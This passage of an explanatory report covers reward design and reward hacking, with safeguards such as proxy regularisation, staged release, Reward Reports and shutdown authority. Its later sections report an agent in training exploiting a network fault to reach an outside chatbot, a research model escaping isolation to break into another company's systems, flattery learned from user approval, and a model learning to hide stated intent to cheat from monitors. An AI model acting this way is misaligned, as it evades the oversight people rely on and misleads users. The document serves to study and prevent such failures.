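where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It becomes very large if the system spends much of its time in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. With a correlation of 0.6, a proxy improvement of 0.9 and a $\chi^2$ of 1, the true reward must improve by at least (0.9 − 0.8)/0.6, or about 0.17. If the proxy improves by 2 but $\chi^2$ rises to 9, the limit is (2 − 2.4)/0.6, or about −0.67, so the apparently better policy could be worse than the original.

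One option is to train the system on the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Companies already do something similar with chatbots, using a measure called KL divergence to keep the model's answers close to those of an earlier version. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that, for decisions over time, the penalty should depend on the situations the system brings about as well as its actions. In their insulin simulation, giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change in actions but eventually takes blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

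The table gives the true reward in three simulations, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| How the system was trained | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no restriction | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, staying close in actions (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, staying close in situations and actions ($\chi^2$) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
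| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the insulin simulation, the proxy reward put saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. Keeping the new policy's actions close to the base policy's brought no improvement over the base policy, but keeping the situations it reached close to the base policy's achieved most of the possible benefit. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each restriction, which a real designer couldn't do.

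Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, protect against every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. After scaling the proxy to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the system maximises

$$r\,\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde\Delta^2}$$

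The formula penalises only the part of the change in behaviour that the improvement in the proxy cannot explain. In the next table, 0 is the base policy's performance, and the earlier method is the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed.

| Simulation | True reward, earlier method | True reward, robust method | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
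| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The robust method improved the worst case everywhere, but gave up about a quarter of the true reward in traffic and a third with the chatbot. The earlier method failed to prevent reward hacking in the pandemic simulation, where it did worse than the base policy. The enormous negative worst-case scores probably exaggerate the danger, since they come from rewards that perhaps no one holds. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested a version limited to weighted sums of known features. It kept nearly all of the true reward in traffic (16.5) and did best in the pandemic simulation (3.7), but its general worst cases were far poorer than the robust method's.

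The worst-case figures also leave out situations that the base policy never reaches, where the correlation provides no information. The designer also has to assume a value for the correlation. Liu and colleagues found no principled way to choose it and suggest starting with a moderate value, because a high one makes the system rely too much on the proxy and a low one makes it too cautious.

All these methods inherit the faults of the behaviour they start from. If doctors have given some patients too little care, a system that stays close to their decisions will probably do the same.

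### Asking a person when unsure

A system that can ask for help has an alternative to making a risky guess or doing nothing. Plaut and colleagues study when asking is enough to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. In their model, the system either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the system tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Small risks therefore add up, and a system that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without catastrophe.

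Their first result is discouraging. In general, a system must either keep asking constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. Their second result gives conditions under which the system can ask less and less often and still end up almost as safe as the mentor. The mentor's advice must carry over to similar situations:

$$\left|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

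Here $\mu$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do in situation $x$, and $L$ is a constant. If $x$ and $x'$ are close, applying the mentor's advice for one to the other adds little risk. The mentor must also follow a rule from a known set that is simple enough to learn, in a precise technical sense.

The first condition is plausible if a nurse advises on a blood sugar reading of 6.0 and the next reading is 6.1. It fails if the pump doesn't record something important. Two nights can look identical in the data even though Ruth drank alcohol on one, which can cause a delayed low. The guarantee also only compares the system with its mentor, so a system that learns from a careless nurse may be just as careless. Earlier methods for deciding when to ask mostly used Bayesian inference, which requires a prior that contains the truth. Plaut and colleagues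 avoid that requirement, but their system must still be given the set of rules the mentor might be using.

Asking also takes people's time. A pump that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. If each patient's pump asks about 1 per cent of its decisions, a nurse responsible for 500 patients will receive 1,440 questions a day, or one a minute. She could not answer them carefully, and many would come at night. The team could have the pump ask only when plausible rewards would lead to different doses and the difference could be dangerous. The pump also needs a safe default in case nobody answers, which for Ruth would probably be her doctor's usual dose.

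### When caution withholds benefits

Any of these methods can keep a system from doing something good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* says the great promise of rewarding outcomes is that a system might find solutions people don't know, such as a cure for cancer. A pump that stays close to what doctors already do is unlikely to find a much better way to dose insulin.

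The simulations by Laidlaw and colleagues give some idea of how much improvement caution can sacrifice. Training on the true reward shows how much improvement over the base policy was possible. The method that stayed close to the base policy in situations and actions achieved about 84 per cent of that improvement in traffic and 86 per cent with insulin, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic simulation. Caution can therefore sacrifice little of the possible improvement in one task and most of it in another, and a designer without the true reward can't calculate the loss in advance.

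This is a good argument against applying the same caution to everything. The team has little reason to limit how the app times exercise prompts, where the stakes are low and a new approach might help Ruth. The argument is weaker against limits on the pump, because the lack of evidence that makes the team doubt the reward also makes them doubt the extra benefit. The team should record which doubt each restriction addresses, so that a trial that settles the doubt can justify lifting the restriction. If the pump handles infections well in a trial, for example, the team could let it move further from the doctor's dose when Ruth is ill, while keeping the maximum dose in place.

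## Releasing in stages, keeping records and revising the reward

The team should lift a restriction on the pump only when evidence from use justifies it. Starting with a few patients lets the team gather that evidence with little harm. The early version of the insulin reward, which subtracted only 20 points for a severe low, would have caused one in each patient about every 25 days. If the company had given that pump to 10,000 patients at once, about 400 of them would have had a severe low on the first day. If the team had instead started with ten patients, with a nurse there to observe and treat them, and stopped after the first severe low, it would have had a 94 per cent chance of finding the fault within a week.

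Small stages miss rarer harms. If patients go $n$ days in total without a severe low, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$ a day, provided that the risk is similar for every patient and every day. Ten patients followed for two weeks give 140 patient-days, so even if none of them has a severe low, the team can rule out only rates above about one in 47 days. To show that severe lows come at least ten years apart on average, as Ruth might want, the team would need about 11,000 patient-days without one, such as 183 patients for 60 days. Each stage should be large enough to test a particular assumption, but small enough that the team could accept the harm if the assumption is wrong.

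### Zhao's evidence ladder

Any fault in a medical system that can be found on paper should be found before patients use the system. Zhao arranges the evidence for such a system into six levels, and the first four don't require patients to try it.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem as written match the care that patients need? | Reasons for the choice of states, actions and reward, with stakeholders' comments | A convenient measure is a poor proxy for patients' benefit |
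| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Checks for missing data, rarely used treatments and hidden reasons for doctors' choices | The system recommends treatments that doctors hardly ever tried |
| Estimation | Does the new policy seem to improve outcomes? | Several estimates with their uncertainty, and a comparison with simple clinical rules | An impressive estimate depends on a few patients |
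| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Results for subgroups, other reward weights and worst cases | A good average hides harm to a small group |
| Prospective study | Does the system help in real care? | Silent trials, randomised prompts and controlled release | Alerts tire the staff, or clinicians change how they work |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, repeated audits and a response to change | Patients, staffing or medical standards change |

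At the formulation rung, Zhao wants a record of who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules nobody may break. The designer also has to check what the data mean. For example, a hospital record may show that a doctor ordered a drug but not that the patient received it.

The estimation rung is where published results can look stronger than they are. Researchers have records of what happened under doctors' decisions and want to know what would have happened under the new policy. One standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen:

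$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right]G_i$$

Here $G_i$ is patient $i$'s return, $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action, and $\mu$ is the doctors' probability of choosing it. If the pump would always give a dose that doctors gave one time in ten, each match multiplies the weight by ten. A patient who matches five times in a row has a weight of 100,000, and only about one patient in 100,000 will match that often. The estimate from a huge database may therefore depend on one or two people. Zhao recommends reporting the effective sample size, which reveals this problem, and using several estimation methods. But the methods can give similar results because they share a mistaken assumption. They also all take the reward as given, so even a perfect estimate would measure the wrong thing if the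 reward were wrong.

Zhao would stress-test rewards by making sensitivity to the reward a main result of any study. If small changes to the reward lead to very different treatment, the researchers have found a problem with the specification and have no grounds for calling one version the best. In the sepsis studies, for example, adding just one term to the reward changed the average fluid dose by 14 per cent.

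In a silent trial, the pump would calculate Ruth's doses every night without delivering them, and her doctor would look for dangerous ones. This carries no risk for Ruth, but it can't show how she would behave with a working pump. She might trust the pump and stop carrying sugar, for instance. Only later stages, with real doses and close supervision, could show that.

Zhao's general principle is that the more immediate and irreversible a system's actions are, the more evidence it should require. A system that suggests ideas to researchers needs less evidence than one that advises a clinician, and a system that controls a device needs the most. On this principle, the health app's team could write down its reasons for the exercise reward, check them with patients and go almost straight to a randomised trial of the prompts, but the pump would need evidence at every stage. The principle doesn't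 account for how hard a problem is to detect, so it requires too little evidence about false taps on "taken".

The ladder comes from a narrative review, for which Zhao followed references from earlier surveys and picked representative studies. Zhao did not test whether teams that use the ladder release safer systems, but explains why somemight want one. Studies of treatment rely mostly on one or two intensive care databases. Studies of health apps randomise more often, but they tend to measure a short-term response instead of lasting health.

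### How a toothbrushing app got its reward

Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth, is a well-documented example of a reward that went from design through simulation to a clinical trial. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, describe the first part of this work. Twice a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a message before the user's usual brushing time. A sensor in the toothbrush then measures the result, which the team scores as

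$$Q=\min(B-P,\;180)$$

where $B$ is the number of seconds of brushing and $P$ the number of seconds of pressing too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 scores 110. The limit of 180 stops the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for too long, although the score still rises beyond the two minutes that dentists recommend.

If $Q$ were the whole reward, the algorithm would have little reason to hold back. It was a contextual bandit, a simple kind of learning algorithm that considers only the immediate reward, and the team believed that a message could never make the next brushing worse. Too many messages might still annoy people until they ignored all of them. The team therefore subtracted a cost for each message:

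$$C=\xi_1\,[\bar Q>111]\,[\bar A>0.5]+\xi_2\,[\bar A>0.8]$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. $\bar Q$ is the user's average brushing score over the past week and $\bar A$ is the share of brushing times with a message, both weighted towards recent days. $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the penalty sizes. If both were 20, the penalty for sending a good brusher one more message would be 20 points if they had recently had messages at 60 per cent of brushing times, and 40 points at 85 per cent. For a poor brusher, the penalties would be 0 and 20 points.

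The formula assumes that people who already brush well lose patience sooner. Domain scientists on the team helped define brushing quality and chose the thresholds of 111, 0.5 and 0.8. The 111 was the median brushing time in an earlier study, after the team capped long sessions at 120 seconds, but the other two thresholds were judgements.

To set the penalties, the team built a simulation from the records of 13 people. Neither they nor the 32 people in the team's other dataset had ever received any messages. The simulation could therefore test whether a penalty worked well if messages annoyed people in the way the team assumed, but not whether messages really had that effect.

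Trella and colleagues trained the algorithm on $Q-C$ but judged it by total brushing quality, $Q$ alone, and other designers could do the same. Keeping the measure of success separate from the reward lets a designer adjust the penalties freely, because a smaller penalty doesn't automatically improve the measured result.

### The Oralytics trial

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each. Because 140 decisions per person provided little data, the team had the algorithm pool everyone's data and update one shared model every Sunday, even though they expected participants to differ.

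The algorithm chose at random whether to send a prompt, with a higher probability of sending one when it rated the prompt as more likely to help. This design, a micro-randomised trial, lets researchers estimate the effect of prompts by comparing similar moments with and without a prompt.

Because the US National Institutes of Health funded the trial, the team had to register its design in advance, including the algorithm. Changing the algorithm halfway would have made it hard to know what the trial had tested. To avoid relying on improvised repairs, the team built an automated monitoring system with three fallbacks.

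| Problem | Fallback |
|---|---|
| A phone doesn't receive the latest schedule of prompts | It uses the last schedule it received, since each schedule covers 70 days |
| The system can't make a new schedule | It decides each prompt with a 50 per cent chance |
| Some data are missing or malformed | It stores them but doesn't learn from them |

Tossing a coin is a reasonable fallback for deciding whether to send a toothbrushing message, because either choice is harmless, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether to give insulin. The safeguards also didn't prevent every failure, as an engineering fault made the data from seven participants unusable.

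Trella and colleagues then reran the algorithm on resampled data from the other 72 participants to examine how it had behaved and reconsider their design. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) later used the trial's data to study the timing of prompts. Participants had reported their usual brushing times for weekdays and for weekends before the trial, and nobody updated these times afterwards. The app therefore assumed that people knew their own habits and would keep them for ten weeks. If someone started working night shifts in the third week, their prompts could have come at the wrong time for the remaining seven weeks.

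None of this shows that Oralytics prevents tooth decay. Everyone in the first phase had the app and an electric toothbrush, so comparing moments with and without a prompt cannot measure the effect of the whole package. The team planned a randomised controlled trial to measure that effect, starting in spring 2025. Even if the prompts improve brushing for 70 days, people may not have fewer cavities years later.

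### Reward Reports

The person who made an assumption may have left the company by the time it fails. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document that records what a system optimises and why, and that its designers keep updating after release. The document has six sections, and the entries below are examples for the insulin pump.

| Section | What the designer records | Example entry |
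|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, how to contact them and when this reward is in force | Version 4, overnight dosing only, in use from 1 March |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, measures watched but not rewarded, and known failures | Reward: hours in range and severe lows. Watched: alarms, sleep and differences between age groups |
| Institutional interface | Stakeholders, whose role the system takes over and how people can contest a decision | Takes over overnight adjustments from the patient. Relatives respond to alarms but have no weight in the reward |
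| Implementation | How the team chose the terms and weights, and how it measures them | The sensor can give a false low when the patient lies on it |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how far their results apply | Silent trial with 40 adults, none of them pregnant |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, what triggers an early review, and a log of changes | Review every three months, or after any severe low |

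The entry about relatives shows why written records are useful. A new engineer might never think of Ruth's grandson, but anyone who reads the entry can ask why the reward gives no weight to people who get up for alarms.

A Reward Report differs from a Model Card, a widely used format that describes a model at one point in time, mainly in its log of changes. A useful entry for the pump might read: "12 March. Raised the penalty for a severe low from 20 to 3,650 points. Patients told us they would accept at most one in ten years. We chose the new figure before seeing results from the second stage." Someone who later doubts the figure can find out what it was based on and who to ask.

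Gilbert and colleagues also want designers to record effects that the system's own data can't capture. In one of their examples, routing software congested suburban streets in Los Gatos, California, by sending drivers through them as a short cut, though each recommendation may have looked sensible alone. Similarly, relatives might trust the pump and stop checking on patients, which would make any later failure more dangerous.

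There is little evidence about how well Reward Reports work in practice. Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for a game-playing program, a film recommender, a traffic project and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Working with BlenderBot's designers raised practical questions, such as which outputs would make the company take the chatbot offline and who could veto its operation. The examples show that people can fill in the form for quite different systems, but not that doing so helps a team find mistakes sooner. A company could easily keep excellent records of warnings and still ignore them.

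### Signs that an assumption has failed

The team should decide before release what would count against each assumption, because almost any result can be explained away afterwards.

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More steps mean the patient is better off | Steps rise, but so do reports of pain | Pause the prompts for these patients and reconsider the step reward |
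| A tap on "taken" means she swallowed the tablet | Taps continue after her prescription should have run out | Stop learning from taps and count tablets |
| She checks the suggested dose | Patients accept deliberately odd doses in a simulator | Treat the advice as automatic dosing and assess it again |
| She accepts the pump's balance of risks | She keeps overriding it in the same direction, or has a severe low | Return to her doctor's dose and ask her again |

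Most of these signs come from outside the reward. A rising reward is poor evidence that the reward is right, as OpenAI discovered when it missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update because users approved of the update. A rising reward is much more informative when an independent measure stays flat or falls, since the divergence suggests that the reward is wrong.

The team also has to count the people who leave. If 60 patients rate the app 8 out of 10 and 40 rate it 3, the average is 6. If the unhappy 40 delete the app, the average rises to 8 although nobody is happier. Zhao warns that a missing response can mean someone has given up on the system, so a designer shouldn't score it as neutral. Zhao also suggests monitoring results for subgroups, how often people override the system, and changes in the actions it chooses.

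### Who may stop the system

Ruth should be able to return to her doctor's dose at any time without giving a reason, and a nurse should be able to do the same for any of her patients. The engineer on call should have the authority to stop every pump without asking a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. Someone outside the product team should have to approve a restart, because a wrong restart can hurt people and a short delay usually won't if the default dose is safe.

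Deciding to stop a model can take much longer than stopping it, as a recent case at OpenAI shows. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 an agent in training exploited a fault in network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself fails.

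A pump that acts every five minutes would make 30 more decisions in two and a half hours. For severe harms, software should therefore stop the pump before a person investigates. OpenAI's monitoring now does something similar by automatically stopping a training job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

Stopping the new version also has to be safe for the people using it, so the team needs to keep the previous version in working order and practise returning to it. But if the new version has changed Ruth's insulin needs over three months, last winter's settings may now be wrong for her.

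### When to assess the system again

Evidence about a system applies to the conditions under which it was collected. Zhao recommends tying every claim to a place, a group of patients, a workflow and a degree of control over treatment. A new hospital, age group or sensor, or new authority for the pump, would each call for another review of the evidence.

After a change, the team can go back to the lowest rung of the ladder that the change affects and work up from there, without starting from nothing each time. Moving the pump to another hospital may leave its purpose unchanged, but the records there could mean something different, so the team should begin again at identification. Letting the pump set mealtime doses changes what it decides and what can go wrong, so the team should begin at formulation.

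The way people use the software can also change without any update to it. Patients may start to rely on suggested doses without checking them, or parents may use an adult app for a child. The team will only notice if it regularly looks at who is using the software and for what.

### How changing the reward can hide a fault

A team has to be able to correct a fault in its reward, but it may change the reward in a way that improves the score without fixing the fault. Suppose the reward in a pilot is the number of good days minus 20 for each severe low. Over 100 days on the old dose, patients average 40 good days and no severe lows, for a score of 40. On the new dose they average 70 good days and 2 severe lows, for a score of 30. The team is disappointed and decides that a penalty of 20 was too harsh. With a penalty of 10, the new dose scores 50 and beats the old one, though the patients' results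 haven't changed.

The lower penalty might be right, but the reason for it has to come from patients, not from the pilot's score. If the team had asked patients beforehand and they had said that ten good days made up for one severe low, the change would be a correction. Either way, the team should report both scores and test the new reward on patients whose results weren't used to choose it.

The more rewards a team tries, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass a pilot by luck. If each bad reward has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. A report that mentioned only that one would look convincing, so the log of changes should include the rewards that the team tried and dropped. Another reason to record them is that designers who work by trial and error often fit the reward to their own algorithm.

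Adding a penalty for each bad behaviour that turns up carries a similar danger. If the pump causes low blood sugar after exercise because the reward undervalues safety in general, a penalty for those lows will fix the complaint but leave patients exposed to lows after alcohol. Before adding a term, the team should ask which assumption produced the behaviour and where else that assumption would matter.

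Registering the plan in advance, as in the Oralytics trial, makes unannounced changes harder. But a team may then have to continue with a reward it has come to doubt, so the plan should include rules for stopping early.

### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

AI companies also release their systems in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the process into research, use by staff and release to the public. As 日本時事新聞 explains, both the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

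| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | The model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | A much wider range of users and tasks, including people who want to cause harm | The model's own behaviour, filters and later investigation |

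Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how it tends to behave. The model goes through more tests before public release, including some by outside organisations if it is among the most capable. Staff also review the warnings that monitoring produced during internal use. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the model. It tightened these requirements after July 2026, when one of its research models escaped its isolation during a security test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

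For the most severe risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for capabilities such as skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal advisory group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The leaders therefore have the final say over a product they also want to sell. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

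A company under pressure may still rush a review. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum of perhaps ten days, later rising to as many as 90, during which staff could use a new model only for safety testing. The period would begin when the company gave an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of the model. A reward designer could similarly file a hash of the reward function and the planned tests before a pilot. Anyone could later check that the team had not altered either, and the company wouldn't have to publish its reward.

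### Do these reviews examine the reward?

OpenAI's reviews mainly examine what a model can do, how it behaves and whether the safeguards would contain it. This focus is reasonable because the reward for a large chatbot combines many signals, some of them learned by other models, so nobody can read it the way they could read the pump's formula. Harmful behaviour also matters whatever its cause, and testers can find it without understanding the reward.

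Testers can try only some situations, and knowing the reward would help them choose which. If they know that users' ratings count towards it, they should test for flattery, especially in conversations where the user wants to hear something untrue. The reward can also affect how much to trust the tests. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning. A reward that penalised such statements could train the model to stop writing them but not to stop cheating, which would make the monitoring results look better than they should.

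OpenAI has moved some way towards reviewing the training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are thorough arguments from evidence like those used in aviation. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. A designer could add a section on the reward that listed each signal, whose judgement it came from, what bad behaviour it might encourage and which test would detect it.

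Such a section would matter most for harms that are hard to see in a single answer. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation. A system that learns from people's approval has a direct incentive to influence that approval, and its designers can see this from the reward before the system misleads any user.
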